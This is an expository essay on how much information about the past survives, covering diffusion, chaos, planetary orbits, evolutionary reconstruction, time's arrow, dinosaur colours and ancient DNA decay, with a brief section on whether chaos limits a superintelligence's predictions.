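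### Friction and merging

In a chaotic system without friction, different pasts always lead to different presents. The differences are too small to measure, but the fundamental laws preserve them. Friction shrinks the differences in the object itself, so very different pasts leave it in nearly the same state.

If two identical pendulums are released 10 and 20 centimeters from the vertical, and friction halves their swings every minute, then after half an hour the swings differ by about a tenth of a nanometer, the width of an atom. If each pendulum is a meter long and weighs a kilogram, random thermal motion at room temperature moves it by about a fifth of that distance. Two or three minutes later, the difference is smaller than the thermal motion, and no measurement of either pendulum could reliably show how far out it started.

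Each minute of running the pendulum backward loses one bit of precision, so the arithmetic resembles that of chaos. But a chaotic system is hard to calculate in both directions, while anyone can predict that the pendulum will soon hang still. Another difference is that the missing information has left the pendulum and is now in the air and the pivot, which took up the energy of the swing. Recovering it would require running a gas backward.

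Merging can also result from describing a system coarsely. Martin's *Probability as a Physical Motive* gives the example of a glass of water that falls from a table and breaks. Many different pasts fit a large-scale description of the puddle and the pieces. Martin points out that, without records, the large-scale past is therefore harder to infer than the large-scale future is to predict, contrary to what people usually assume.

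### Running diffusion backwards

Diffusion is a common example of merging, and its mathematics shows which parts of the past disappear first. Suppose someone lays down dye in still water in stripes, with the concentration rising and falling smoothly across them. If the stripes repeat every *w* meters and the dye has diffusion constant *D*, then after a time *t* the contrast has fallen by a factor of

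e^(4π²*Dt*/*w*²)

To run the process backward, you multiply the contrast by the same factor, but this also multiplies any error in the measurement. Since the width is squared and in the exponent, narrow stripes are far harder to recover than wide ones. For a small dye molecule, *D* is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ square meters per second. After ten minutes the results are as follows:

| Width of one full stripe | Factor by which contrast falls, and by which errors grow in reverse |
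|---|---|
| 2 mm | 19 |
| 1 mm | 140,000 |
| 0.5 mm | 4 × 10²⁰ |

If the measurement is accurate to a thousandth of the original contrast, the 2-millimeter stripes can be recovered with an error of about 2%. For 1-millimeter stripes, the error is 140 times their original contrast. A program that runs diffusion backward without any safeguard therefore produces a picture full of strong fine detail that is almost all amplified noise. The usual remedy is to suppress the fine detail or fill it in from a prior, though detail filled in this way is a plausible substitute for the original.

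More accurate measurement helps only a little. The finest stripes that stand out from the noise are about 1.3 millimeters wide at an accuracy of one part in a thousand, and about 0.9 millimeters wide at one part in a million. No instrument can remove the limit set by the random motion of the dye molecules, which makes even a perfect count of *N* molecules vary by about one part in √*N*. Detecting the half-millimeter stripes would take more than 10⁴¹ molecules of dye, and a glass of water contains fewer than 10²⁵ molecules of any kind.

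### Retrodiction entropy

Rupprecht and Vural (2018), in *Limits on Inferring the Past*, put these cases on one scale. They start with a prior over the possible initial states and the probability that each one leads to each final state. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of each initial state once someone has observed the final one. The Shannon entropy of those probabilities is the retrodiction entropy, the number of bits still missing about the past. Averaged over all the final states that might turn up,

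retrodiction entropy = prior entropy − mutual information between the initial and final states

In the earlier example of a system that is always in state 0 or state 1, the prior entropy was 1 bit and the final state provided 0.81 bits of information, so the retrodiction entropy is 0.19 bits. If the final state provides no information, the retrodiction entropy equals the prior entropy.

They also compare retrodiction with prediction. If the initial state comes from the equilibrium distribution, knowledge of the past and of the future fades at exactly the same rate. If the particles start out more concentrated than at equilibrium, as is usual for a gas that has just escaped from a bottle, a later observer can infer more about where they were than an observer at the start could predict about where they would go.

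Their main physical example is a cluster of particles released together from an unknown point and jostled at random by their surroundings. An observer sees where the particles end up and tries to work out where they started. The answer depends on the landscape of forces they move through:

- **Flat.** The particles spread out evenly around the starting point, so their average position is a good estimate of it. The estimate gets worse slowly. In each dimension, one more bit is lost every time the elapsed time quadruples, and four times as many particles would make up for it.
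- **Trapping.** The particles sit in a bowl that pulls them toward the middle, and the influence of the starting point shrinks exponentially while the jostling continues. The loss soon reaches a constant number of bits per unit of time, as with the pendulum.
- **Dispersing.** The particles sit on a hill and roll away from the top. The loss levels off, and some information about the starting point remains however long the observer waits.

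In the flat and trapping cases, these rates apply when the observer has no idea where the particles started. If the observer instead has a bell-curve prior over the starting positions, the retrodiction entropy levels off at the entropy of that prior, quickly in the trapping case and very slowly in the flat case.

The hill preserves information because it magnifies small differences in the starting point. It also magnifies the early jostling, but later jostling matters less and less once the particles are far apart and moving fast. An unstable system can therefore keep a good record of its past. For example, it is very hard to predict which way a pencil balanced on its tip will fall, but the direction of the fall shows which way it was leaning.

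### Chaos and the logistic map

Rupprecht and Vural then tried a chaotic system, the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number *x* between 0 and 1 with *rx*(1 − *x*), where the constant *r* determines how the map behaves. They divided the interval into 500 bins of random width, started 10,000 points in each, gave every starting position equal probability and ran the map for up to 500 steps. An observer who knows which bin a point ended in tries to infer where it began.

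When *r* is low, every starting point settles on the same value, so the final bin provides no information about the start. As *r* increases, the map begins to alternate between two values. At any given step, half the starting points are on one value and half on the other, so the observer learns one bit. The cycle then doubles to four values, which gives two bits, and to eight, which gives three. The doublings come closer together until the map becomes chaotic at about *r* = 3.57, where the final state provides the most information about the start. With infinitely many bins, the information would grow without limit at that point.

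Retrodictability peaks at the onset of chaos, where there are many separate cycles for a point to fall into. It then declines as *r* increases further and the groups of starting points mix, so chaos does not help retrodiction in general. By about *r* = 3.68, the mixing is complete and the final bin is almost useless again, except at certain values of *r* where the map returns to regular cycles. Even at the peak, the observer learns only which group a point came from, which with 500 bins is at most about 9 bits of information.

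The logistic map also merges states at every step, since 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.21*r*. Frictionless gases and planets never merge states, so the result does not carry over to them. It does show that a system can be perfectly predictable even when its past cannot be recovered, as happens with the map at low *r*.

### Planets and rock layers

The orbits of the planets are also chaotic, but errors in calculating them grow very slowly. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. *Applying Astronomical Solutions and Milanković Forcing in the Earth Sciences* (Zeebe and Kocken, 2024) gives a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years for the inner solar system. An error therefore doubles about every 3.5 million years, and the calculation loses one bit of precision each time. An error of one centimeter grows to the distance between the Earth and the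 Sun in about 150 million years.

Better methods have extended the calculations much further back. In 1991, a direct simulation of the planets showed that earlier formulas for the Earth's orbit were inaccurate beyond about 1 to 1.5 million years ago. In 2003, another simulation differed strongly from a 1990 solution by the time it reached 24 million years ago. Today's solutions agree until about 50 million years ago, and Hoang, Mogavero and Laskar (2021), in *Chaotic diffusion of the fundamental frequencies in the Solar System*, put the limit of reliability at 60 million. *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012) describes exact calculation beyond 100 million years as practically impossible. Even if someone knew the Earth's position to within 10⁻³⁵ meters, errors growing with a Lyapunov time of 5 million years would make the calculation useless after about 530 million years, little more than a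 tenth of the solar system's age.

Outside disturbances matter much less here than they do in a gas. *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions* (2025) tested a hypothetical case in which the star HD 7977 came within 3,896 Earth–Sun distances of the Sun 2.86 million years ago. The calculated shape of the Earth's orbit still matched the standard solution back to about 70 million years ago.

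Geologists can use rocks to study the Earth's orbit further back than it can be reliably calculated. The orbit becomes more and less elongated in cycles of about 100,000 and 405,000 years. Together with changes in the tilt and direction of the Earth's axis, these cycles alter how much sunlight reaches each part of the planet and when. Layers of sediment record the resulting changes in climate. In the recent past, the 100,000-year cycle has weakened for a while about every 2.4 million years. Different calculated histories of the orbit put these weak intervals at different dates, so a geologist who finds the intervals in a sequence of layers can rule out some of the histories. *La2010* (2011) describes a similar test that uses changes in the strength of the 405,000-year cycle.

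The rocks are far less precise than a telescope. *La2010* acknowledges that they constrain only the broad features of the orbit, and they could never show where the Earth was on a particular day. But the sediment formed while the orbit had the shape in question, so using it as evidence does not require calculating back through tens of millions of years of chaotic motion. Erosion and uncertain dating introduce errors, but these do not double every 3.5 million years. No amount of further calculation from the planets' present measured positions could replace this evidence. According to Zeebe and Kocken, geologists are now extending the method to rocks hundreds of millions and even billions of years old. They hope to build a "Geological Orrery", named after the mechanical models that show how the planets move.

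### Does chaos limit a superintelligence?

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, AI Impacts, 2023) argues that chaos limits what any intelligence can predict. Even a mind with unlimited computing power would make measurement errors, and quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms. In a chaotic system, that uncertainty soon grows large enough to spoil a prediction. Detailed weather forecasts, for example, become worse than historical averages after about ten days. Heninger and Johnson suspect that the human brain is also partly chaotic, which would make people harder to predict and manipulate.

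On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* commented that it matters a great deal who is predicting, because a superintelligence might collect far better data and so predict things that people cannot. Another commenter pointed out that any finite precision still gives only a finite prediction horizon. The two points are compatible, and Heninger and Johnson themselves acknowledge in a note that better data extends the horizon, though only logarithmically.

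The size of that extension depends on the system. A millionfold improvement in measurement would add fewer than nine bounces in pinball, another 69 million years into the past in astronomy, and about half a nanosecond in air. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, in *Physics Today*, describes a later result by Edward Lorenz, the meteorologist best known for the butterfly effect, that some turbulent flows may have a fixed time horizon that no reduction in the initial error can extend. Small eddies change faster than large ones, so each refinement of the measurement gains less time than the last.

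Other critics answer that an agent can often control what it cannot predict. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which swings chaotically but stays upright if its support vibrates fast enough. This weakens any claim that chaos would keep a superintelligence from achieving its goals, but it doesn't help with reconstructing the past, which nobody can control. The nearest equivalent to control is to record information before it is lost.

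Heninger and Johnson's proposed limit is therefore more convincing for retrodiction than for action, but it applies only to working backward from the present state of a chaotic system. A superintelligence could also search for independent traces, as geologists do. Nobody could calculate from today's atmosphere whether it rained in London on the night Carlyle's manuscript burned, but a neighbor's diary might record it.

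## How much surviving traces can say about the past

Even a neighbor's diary entry about rain that night in 1835 would be imperfect evidence. The neighbor may have written it a week late, an heir may have miscopied it, and some of the ink may have faded. Each step between the rain and the reader can lose information about the weather that later steps cannot restore.

### Why analysis cannot add information

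Sober and Steel express this with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Suppose a distant cause D influences a nearer cause P, which influences an effect E. Suppose also that P "screens off" D from E, meaning that for anyone who knows P, learning D as well would not change the probabilities of E. Then the mutual information *I* satisfies

*I*(D, E) ≤ *I*(D, P) and *I*(D, E) ≤ *I*(P, E)

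If an heir copies a diary entry about one night's weather and has no other source for that night, the copy holds at most as much information about the weather as the original did. It holds less if the diarist and the heir both record imperfectly.

An analysis of the copy is one more link in the chain. Its result depends on the weather only through the copy, so even a better statistical method or a superintelligence cannot extract more information about the weather from the copy than it contains. A historian who knows from records of other nights that winter nights in London are often wet starts from a better prior, but that knowledge does not add to the information in the copy.

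A new trace can help because it reaches the analyst by a separate route. In the two-state system described earlier, where the present matches the past with probability 0.96 or 0.98, one observation provides 0.81 bits out of a possible 1. A second, independent trace of the same quality would raise the total to 0.94 bits. Reanalyzing the first trace can never yield more than 0.81 bits, though it may well yield more than a poor first analysis did.

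### How fast information fades

The inequality leaves open how much each step loses. A second theorem, the Markov chain convergence theorem, describes the long run for a system that moves step by step among a finite number of states. It has four assumptions:

- The probability of moving from one state to another is the same at every step.
- The system can get from any state to any other, though perhaps not directly.
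- The system does not move in a fixed rhythm. It is enough that it can always stay where it is for a step.
- The present state screens off everything earlier from the future.

For any such system, the mutual information between past and present approaches zero as the interval grows, and it does so exponentially fast.

Whether the theorem applies to a real lineage or archive is an empirical question. Sober and Steel give an example where it does not. Suppose a population contains two versions of a trait, A and B, and no mutation ever turns one into the other. Once every member has A, the population stays that way, which violates the theorem's second assumption. If the trait spreads by chance alone, a population that was once 100% A is 20 times more likely to be all A today than one that was once 5% A, even after unlimited time. How probable each past is still depends on the prior.

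For a case where the theorem does apply, take a character with two states, such as the presence or absence of a spot on a wing, that flips with probability 1% per step. Each step multiplies the correlation between the present state and the original one by 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so after *n* steps the correlation is 0.98ⁿ. If both original states were equally likely, the information fades as follows:

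| Steps | Chance that the state matches the original | Correlation | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 68% | 0.36 | 0.098 |
| 100 | 57% | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| 200 | 51% | 0.018 | 0.0002 |

After 100 steps a single descendant is hardly better than a coin toss, and the retrodiction entropy is 0.987 bits out of 1.

### Many poor witnesses

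We can reconstruct an ancestor more accurately when it has many descendants. Suppose 151 lineages split from one ancestor at once and evolve separately for 100 steps. Each then matches the ancestor only 57% of the time, but the state that most of them share matches it about 95% of the time.

Real lineages seldom separate all at once. In a 100-step history, two species that split 10 steps ago share the first 90 steps, so a flip during that stretch makes both of them misleading evidence about the ancestor. Evans, Kenyon and colleagues (2000), in *Broadcasting on Trees and the Ising Model*, worked out how fast lineages have to multiply to make up for this. Suppose every lineage splits into *b* branches at regular intervals, and the character at the end of a branch differs from the character at its beginning with probability ε. If *b*(1 − 2ε)² is greater than 1, the latest generation as a whole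 keeps some information about the ancestor however long the process runs. If it is less than 1, that information approaches zero even though the number of descendants keeps growing.

In the example, a branch *k* steps long has a correlation of 0.98ᵏ between its ends. If each lineage splits in two, the condition is

2 × 0.98²ᵏ > 1

which holds when *k* is less than about 17.2. Lineages must therefore double at least about every 17 steps. The reason is that the information in a single lineage, once it is small, is proportional to the square of the correlation, and this halves about every 17 steps. The number of lineages has to grow at least as fast as the content of each one shrinks.

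Descendants can reveal far more about their ancestor on one side of the threshold than on the other. Evans and colleagues proved that the descendants together never carry more information about the ancestor than the sum of what each carries alone. If lineages double every 25 steps, there are about a trillion after 1,000 steps, but together they carry at most about two millionths of a bit of information about the ancestor. If lineages double every 10 steps, another of their bounds guarantees that the best method identifies the ancestor's state at least 75% of the time, however distant the ancestor is.

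The calculation assumes endless doubling, which never happens, and it counts many descendants that extinction removes. The result also assumes that flips are equally likely in both directions, although *The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels* extends the threshold to cases where one direction is slightly more likely. Many degraded copies can together preserve information that each has nearly lost, and this principle applies equally to genomes rebuilt from descendants and to languages that gradually replace their words.

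The choice of method also matters, because a method can waste information, though it cannot create any. *Survey*, Mossel's review of the mathematics, points out that a majority vote works all the way to the threshold. Biologists have often used parsimony instead, which means choosing the ancestral states that require the fewest changes. On a tree whose branches each split in two, parsimony fails in the long run if the chance of a difference between the ends of a branch is 1/8 or more. In the example, this happens when the splits are at least 15 steps apart. With splits every 15, 16 or 17 steps, the descendants still contain information about a remote ancestor that a majority vote could recover but parsimony could not.

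An ancestor's state can be harder to infer when a character has more than two possible states. Mossel describes cases where the number of descendants in each state gives no information about the ancestor, but the arrangement of those states across the tree does.

Branching can also make an older event easier to reconstruct than a recent one. In an example from Sober and Steel, a recent ancestor has two living descendants and a more ancient one has a hundred, including those two. The two hold at least as much information about the recent ancestor as about the ancient one, because anything they inherited from the ancient one passed through the recent one. But all hundred together may hold more information about the ancient ancestor than about the recent one.

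### What natural selection hides

The rate of loss also depends on what drove the change. Sober and Steel compared five kinds of evolution using the Moran model, in which a population has a fixed size and at each step one member reproduces and one dies. They supposed that every member now has trait A and asked how strongly this favors the hypothesis that *i* members had it in the past over the hypothesis that *j* did, where *i* is larger than *j*. They measured this with a likelihood ratio, the probability of today's population under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second.

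If A and B are equally fit, so that chance alone changes their numbers (a process called drift), the ratio after unlimited time without mutation is *i*/*j*. If selection favors one of them at a constant rate, the ratio is

(1 − *c*ⁱ) / (1 − *c*ʲ)

where *c* is the fitness of B divided by that of A. Take 50 past carriers against 5. Drift gives a ratio of 10. If A is the fitter trait, with *c* = 0.9, the ratio is only 2.4, because a favored trait is likely to take over from almost any starting point. If A is the less fit, with *c* = 1.1, the ratio is 191. A harmful trait had little chance of reaching everyone unless it was already common.

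The other two kinds of selection depend on how common a trait is. The present reveals more about the past than under drift when selection favors the majority trait, because a trait that starts in the majority tends to stay there, and less than under drift when selection favors the minority trait. Sober and Steel proved these two results only for cases where *j* is below half the population. They also could not say whether the present reveals more under selection for the majority trait or under selection against A, because the answer depends on the particular numbers.

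They connect the result with Darwin's remark that adaptations are "almost valueless" for working out how animals are related. Whales and fish both have fins because fins help in water, so the resemblance is poor evidence of common descent, and a shared trait that had no use would be much better evidence.

The ranking covers only long but finite times when mutation is rare enough. The model leaves out populations that grow and crash, traits with many versions, and selection that changes direction. A biologist would also have to know which process had shaped the population, and its present state may not be enough to determine that.

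Such inferences are needed even when there are fossils, because a fossil may come from an extinct cousin rather than an ancestor, and soft parts, molecules and behavior rarely fossilize. Fossils also decay, so the convergence theorem can apply to them too.

### Why there are records of the past and not of the future

Reconstruction assumes that traces come from the past. The fundamental laws of physics do not explain why they would, because the laws work equally well in both directions of time, and the usual statistical argument for the second law of thermodynamics counts against the assumption. Nearly all the microscopic arrangements that fit a half-melted ice cream lead to a more melted one. Since the laws are reversible, nearly all of them also came from a more melted one. *Topics on Foundations of Physics* (2026) calls this a "disastrous retrodiction", because it implies that anyone who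 remembers the ice cream being firmer is probably wrong. By the same reasoning, according to *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws* (2020), a shoe of Napoleon's dug out of the ground would most likely be the product of random fluctuations.

The standard remedy is to postulate that the universe had very low entropy shortly after the Big Bang. The philosopher David Albert named this postulate the Past Hypothesis. As *Taming Entanglement* (2025) explains, the probabilities themselves can stay symmetric in time, and the postulate discards every history that did not start in such a state. The postulate is part of the prior, as is Hartle's theory of the initial state.

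This leaves open how low entropy in the past produces footprints and photographs. Rovelli (2020), in *Memory and entropy*, answers with a model of heavy balls flying around a room where pendulums hang almost still. Occasionally a ball sets a pendulum swinging, and friction slowly stops it. Someone who sees one pendulum swinging widely can infer that a ball hit it recently, but not that a ball is about to hit it, because a collision that absorbed almost all of the pendulum's energy would be extremely improbable.

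Three conditions are enough to produce such traces. The two systems must interact rarely, so that they do not soon reach the same temperature. One must start out hotter than the other, with more energy per moving part, and this difference makes the starting entropy low. The colder system must also settle down slowly, or the trace will not last. Meteorites and the surface of the Moon meet all three conditions, and so do people walking on sand. If the balls and the pendulums had the same temperature, energy would pass either way equally often, and we could infer nothing about the past from a swinging pendulum.

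Rovelli also derives a limit on the information that such a memory can hold:

*I* < [*C*(*T*ₑ − *T*ₘ)² / (*kT*ₑ*T*ₘ)] × (1 − e^(−τₘ/τₑₘ))

Here *T*ₑ and *T*ₘ are the temperatures of the hot surroundings and the cold memory, *C* is the memory's heat capacity, τₘ is the time the memory takes to settle, and τₑₘ is the time the two systems take to reach a common temperature. Dividing the result by ln 2 converts it from natural units to bits. The limit is loose. A foot that puts one joule of energy into sand at 300 K creates entropy equivalent to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits, far more than anyone could read from a footprint. In practice, wind and tide restrict what a footprint preserves much more than thermodynamics does.

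*Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* (Hutter, 2024) defines a record as a system that encodes the state of another system at another time, whatever laws the other system follows. A photograph is a record in this sense because it can capture any scene, even one that nobody could have predicted, while an almanac's list of next year's eclipses is not, because it depends on the Moon's regular motion. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (Ebtekar, 2021) shows that in a simplified universe with reversible laws and a special starting state, systems can lose information about each other freely but gain it only by interacting. In this universe, any dependence between two things goes back to a past interaction or to the starting state.

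### Inferring a common cause

If dependences come from earlier interactions, two traces that agree may have a single source. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the example of two actors in a troupe, and *Conjunctive forks and temporally asymmetric inference* (Sober and Barrett 1992) works through it with numbers. Each actor falls ill about one day in a hundred. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about one day in 10,000, but both are ill on nearly one day in a hundred. If they eat together, an occasional bad meal explains this. Once we know whether the food was bad, one actor's illness gives no further information about the other's, which is what it means to say that the meal "screens off" each illness from the other.

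Sober and Barrett disagree with Reichenbach's claim that any two correlated simultaneous events have a common cause of this kind. Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice are correlated because both have risen over the past two centuries, but nobody thinks they have a common cause. Sober and Barrett also doubt his claim that the second law rules out the reverse pattern, in which a common effect screens off its causes from each other without any earlier common cause. They do find that the reverse pattern is less robust. If the troupe's food goes bad more often, or a drug makes one actor less likely to fall ill, the meal still screens off the illnesses from each other. A common effect screens off its causes only if several probabilities happen to match exactly, so a small change in any of them breaks the pattern.

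Two traces that agree are good evidence of a common source only when the researcher can rule out separate causes, such as two unrelated trends.

### Does nature leave enough traces?

In *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science*, the philosopher Carol Cleland (2011) thinks that past events usually leave more than enough traces. She bases this on what David Lewis called the asymmetry of overdetermination. An event typically has many separate effects, and a small part of them is enough to show that it happened. A researcher can therefore do without most of the traces, but needs a "smoking gun", a new trace that one hypothesis explains better than its rivals.

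Her main example is the extinction that ended the age of the dinosaurs. Before 1980, paleontologists took at least six explanations seriously, including disease, a nearby supernova, volcanoes and a meteorite, and most suspected that nobody would ever know which was right. Then the geologist Walter Alvarez and his father Luis, a physicist, examined the thin layer of clay that marks the extinction. They planned to work out how long the clay had taken to form from its iridium, a metal that meteoritic dust delivers at a steady rate. They found 30 times as much iridium in the clay as in the limestone on either side. That left only a meteorite or volcanoes, which can bring iridium up from the mantle. Geologists then found quartz grains in the clay with a pattern of fractures known at the time only from meteor craters and nuclear test sites.

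This convinced most scientists that there had been an impact, but not that it had caused the extinction. For evidence of the cause, researchers went back to the fossils. Ammonites, a group of shelled sea animals, continue up to the clay and then vanish. Pollen from flowering plants stops at the same level, and above it are masses of spores from ferns, which quickly colonize devastated ground. Cleland notes that the case for an impact did not need the crater in Mexico, though people often treat it as the decisive find. If the meteorite had landed in the ocean, seafloor movement would almost certainly have destroyed the crater, and the case would have been nearly as strong.

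In *Making Prehistory*, Derek Turner, another philosopher of science, compares natural processes to a criminal who removes clues from a crime scene. Scientists' own theories of how fossils form imply that most of the evidence is gone, and he gave the colors of the dinosaurs as an example of something we would never know.

He soon lost that bet. In 2008, Jakob Vinther and colleagues showed that fossil feathers can preserve melanosomes, the tiny structures that hold pigment. Their shape varies with the pigment, which biologists can check in living birds. In 2010, another team used melanosomes to infer that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had chestnut or reddish-brown stripes on its tail. Scientists had known about fossil feathers since 1861, so the information had been available for well over a century before anyone thought to look for it.

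In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, Turner (2015) concedes that he lost the bet but maintains his argument. He says that one success cannot justify general optimism, just as one failure cannot justify general pessimism, and that an answer often leads to finer questions that are harder to settle. Examples include whether hatchlings were a different color from adults, and how dinosaurs looked to one another, since they probably saw ultraviolet light, as birds do. Even the answers so far are open to revision. One team reported that the early bird *Archaeopteryx* had black wing feathers, but another used X-rays to map chemical remnants of pigment across a whole feather and concluded that it was pale with dark edges.

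Turner also distinguishes predictions about existing methods from predictions about all future ones. Before 2008, it was quite safe to say that existing methods would not reveal the dinosaurs' colors, but much riskier to say that no future method would. He still thinks some predictions of the second kind are reasonable, such as that nobody will ever learn exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive just before the asteroid hit.

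Another reason for optimism, according to Adrian Currie, is that historical scientists will use almost any method that works, which he calls "methodological omnivory". The work on feathers drew on electron microscopes, living birds, squid ink and X-ray chemistry. Currie also argues that researchers rely on connections between past events as well as on direct traces of each one. For example, no fossil preserves the color-sensing cells of a dinosaur's eye, but living birds and reptiles have four kinds, which suggests that their common ancestors did too. Such reasoning can help establish a fact that left no direct trace, but it is still subject to the data processing inequality, since the conclusion can be no better than the evidence for the linked event and the strength of the link.

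Cleland's claim is most convincing for large events with worldwide effects. An asteroid impact scattered iridium over the whole planet, and choosing among six equally likely explanations takes only 2.6 bits of information. An exact head count takes about 20 bits if any number up to a million is equally likely, and a single birth or death would have changed the count but almost nothing else. Overdetermination also doesn't guarantee that we can get to the traces. Reflected light carried away many copies of Carlyle's text, and all of them are out of reach.

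The examples on both sides are also a biased sample. The impact and the feathers are famous because they surprised people, and Turner chose the tyrannosaur count because it looks hopeless. A fairer test would list questions that specialists had declared unanswerable by some date, such as 1980, and count how many have since been answered. A high proportion would favor Cleland and Currie, especially if unrelated methods agreed, while Turner would be favored if most remained open after decades of better instruments.

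Experiments on decay can help with individual questions. One team put feathers under high heat and pressure to imitate fossilization and found that the melanosomes shrank, which matters because researchers infer color partly from their shape and size. Another studied chicken feathers to learn how to tell melanosomes from the impressions of microbes. If a structure stays readable after such treatment, there is reason for optimism about recovering what it records. Pessimism is most justified when every known route from the event to the present includes a step that erases the difference in question. The tyrannosaur count comes close to this, because only a tiny fraction of any species fossilizes, and those few animals would leave much the same bones whether the total was one higher or lower.

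## Recovering a genome from remains, relatives and descendants

Nobody can read a tyrannosaur's genome from its bones. DNA starts to break up when an animal dies, and at the rates geneticists have measured, 66 million years is far too long for it to remain readable. If an animal died a few thousand years ago, or even a million years ago in frozen ground, the surviving fragments may be enough to work out much of its genome. When no remains survive, living relatives and descendants still carry copies of some of it.

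### From a scrap of bone to a sequence

*A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* describes how researchers recovered a genome from well-preserved remains. They started with a small piece of bone from Denisova Cave in Siberia that nobody could identify by its shape. Its proteins showed that it came from a human or a close relative. The team drilled out 14.1 milligrams of powder, extracted the DNA and prepared the fragments for sequencing.

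The machine turns the fragments into short strings of letters in no particular order. Software then compares each string with a reference genome, a sequence already worked out for the same species or a close relative, to find the one place where it fits. Geneticists call this mapping. In this case, 73% of the fragments longer than 35 letters matched a single place in the human genome.

Most old bones yield far less, because microbes colonize them after death and leave their own DNA. Ramos-Madrigal, Iraeta-Orbegozo and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA preservation in the Caribbean*, sequenced 318 human bones and teeth from 33 archaeological sites. In the median sample, 0.3% of the DNA was human. The average was 17.4% for the dense bone around the inner ear, 1.2% for teeth and 0.01% for ribs and long bones. When the share is this low, researchers can use probes that bind to human DNA and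 pull it out. In 82 Caribbean samples, this increased the yield at the targeted positions 280-fold on average.

A DNA fragment that matches the human genome may have come from an archaeologist who handled the bone. Researchers distinguish old DNA from new by looking for chemical damage. Over time, the base cytosine (C) tends to turn into uracil, mostly near the ends of fragments, and sequencing machines read uracil as thymine (T). In the Neandertal bone, about 30% of the Cs at one end of the fragments and 27% at the other appeared as Ts. Modern DNA lacks this pattern. The team estimated that about 1% of the human DNA was modern contamination.

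Each milligram of powder held about 1.6 billion DNA molecules. About half of them passed every check, enough to cover the whole genome roughly 15 times. This overlap helps correct errors. If nine fragments have a C at some position and a tenth has a T near its end, the T is probably damage.

The reconstructed genome has a gap wherever no fragment covers it. Researchers can leave the gap blank, copy the reference, or guess the missing letters from nearby ones, since people who share one stretch of DNA often share the next. Guessing partly recovers the original because it uses surviving traces of it, while copying the reference only provides a plausible substitute.

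### How random breaks destroy a sequence

Suppose that each link between neighboring bases has the same small chance *k* of breaking in any year. A stretch of *L* bases has about *L* links, so it survives one year with probability (1 − *k*)ᴸ. After *t* years, the probability that it is still whole is very nearly

e^(−*kLt*)

*The half-life of DNA in bone* (2012) tested this on 158 radiocarbon-dated bones of moa, the extinct giant birds of New Zealand. It measured mitochondrial DNA, a small separate genome that each cell holds in many copies. The best estimate of *k* was 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ per base per year, in ground with an effective temperature of 13.1 °C. At that rate, a 242-base stretch has a half-life of ln 2 / (242*k*), or 521 years. Half-life is inversely proportional to length, so a 30-base stretch has a half-life of about 4,200 years.

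The same model gives an average fragment length of 1/(*kt*). At the moa rate, the results are as follows:

| Years since death | Average fragment length (bases) | Chance that a 100-base stretch is whole | Chance that a 30-base stretch is whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 182 | 58% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 18 | 0.4% | 19% |
| 50,000 | 4 | 10⁻¹² | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 10⁻²⁴ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

A sequence can survive even when each copy of it has a low chance of surviving, because an animal has an enormous number of cells, each with its own copy of the genome, and the breaks fall in different places in each copy. At the moa rate, about 15 million copies would leave an average of one intact example of a given 30-base stretch after 100,000 years. But the number of copies needed doubles every 4,200 years, reaching about 2 × 10¹⁴ by 200,000 years, so grinding up more bone extends the limit only slightly.

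DNA fragments also become too short to place in the genome before they disappear. Identifying one position in a genome of 3 billion bases takes about 31.5 bits of information, and each base in a fragment provides at most 2, so a fragment needs at least 16 bases. Repeated sequences, damage and microbial DNA raise the practical minimum to about 30 bases.

Suppose all the DNA in a bone had broken into pieces of 10 bases. There are about a million possible 10-base sequences, and each occurs about 2,900 times on average in a genome of 3 billion bases. A perfect count of each sequence would be a list of about a million numbers containing at most about 34 million bits of information, whereas storing the genome takes 6 billion bits. Every base would still be in the bone, but no method could recover their order from the pieces alone. Only the genomes of close relatives could supply most of the missing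 information.

### Why decay rates differ

Temperature has the largest effect on how well DNA survives. *DNA Preservation in Vertebrate Samples* (Natale, Pokorný and Vaněk, 2026) cites an estimate that cooling by 20 °C slows damage to the bases by a factor of 10 to 25. Water breaks DNA's backbone, acid speeds this up, and most soil microbes have enzymes that cut DNA. In the Caribbean, bones from limestone sites tend to yield more DNA than bones from acidic volcanic soils.

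These conditions can vary so much within a single site that they hide the effect of age. The moa bones came from one small region, yet age explained only 39% of the variation in how well their DNA was preserved. Ramos-Madrigal and colleagues found no clear link between age and preservation across 102 dated individuals, but when they compared only 11 inner-ear bones from a single Cuban site, the older ones had significantly more damaged cytosine.

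Damage is good evidence that DNA is old but poor evidence of its exact age, and machine learning has not solved this problem. Kazanskii, Golikova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the feasibility of machine learning for ancient DNA age prediction*, trained models to estimate age from the damage in 199 human genomes between about 500 and 12,000 years old. The best model was wrong by 1,669 years on average, compared with 2,064 years for guessing the average age every time, a difference that could have been due to chance. The models had seemed to do well when samples from the same publication appeared in both the training and the test data, but they were only learning to recognize the publication.

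Published decay rates also depend on the type of DNA and the tissue it comes from. Nuclear DNA, which makes up nearly all of the genome, decayed at least twice as fast as mitochondrial DNA in the moa bones. Porrelli, Fornasiero and colleagues (2026), in *Patterns of aDNA damage through time and environments*, sequenced 573 dried plants collected over 220 years and found that their DNA decayed almost eight times as fast as in moa bone. Leaves lack the hard mineral that shields DNA in bone. Laboratory measurements can also be misleading, since experiments in acid had predicted decay almost 400 times faster than the moa bones showed.

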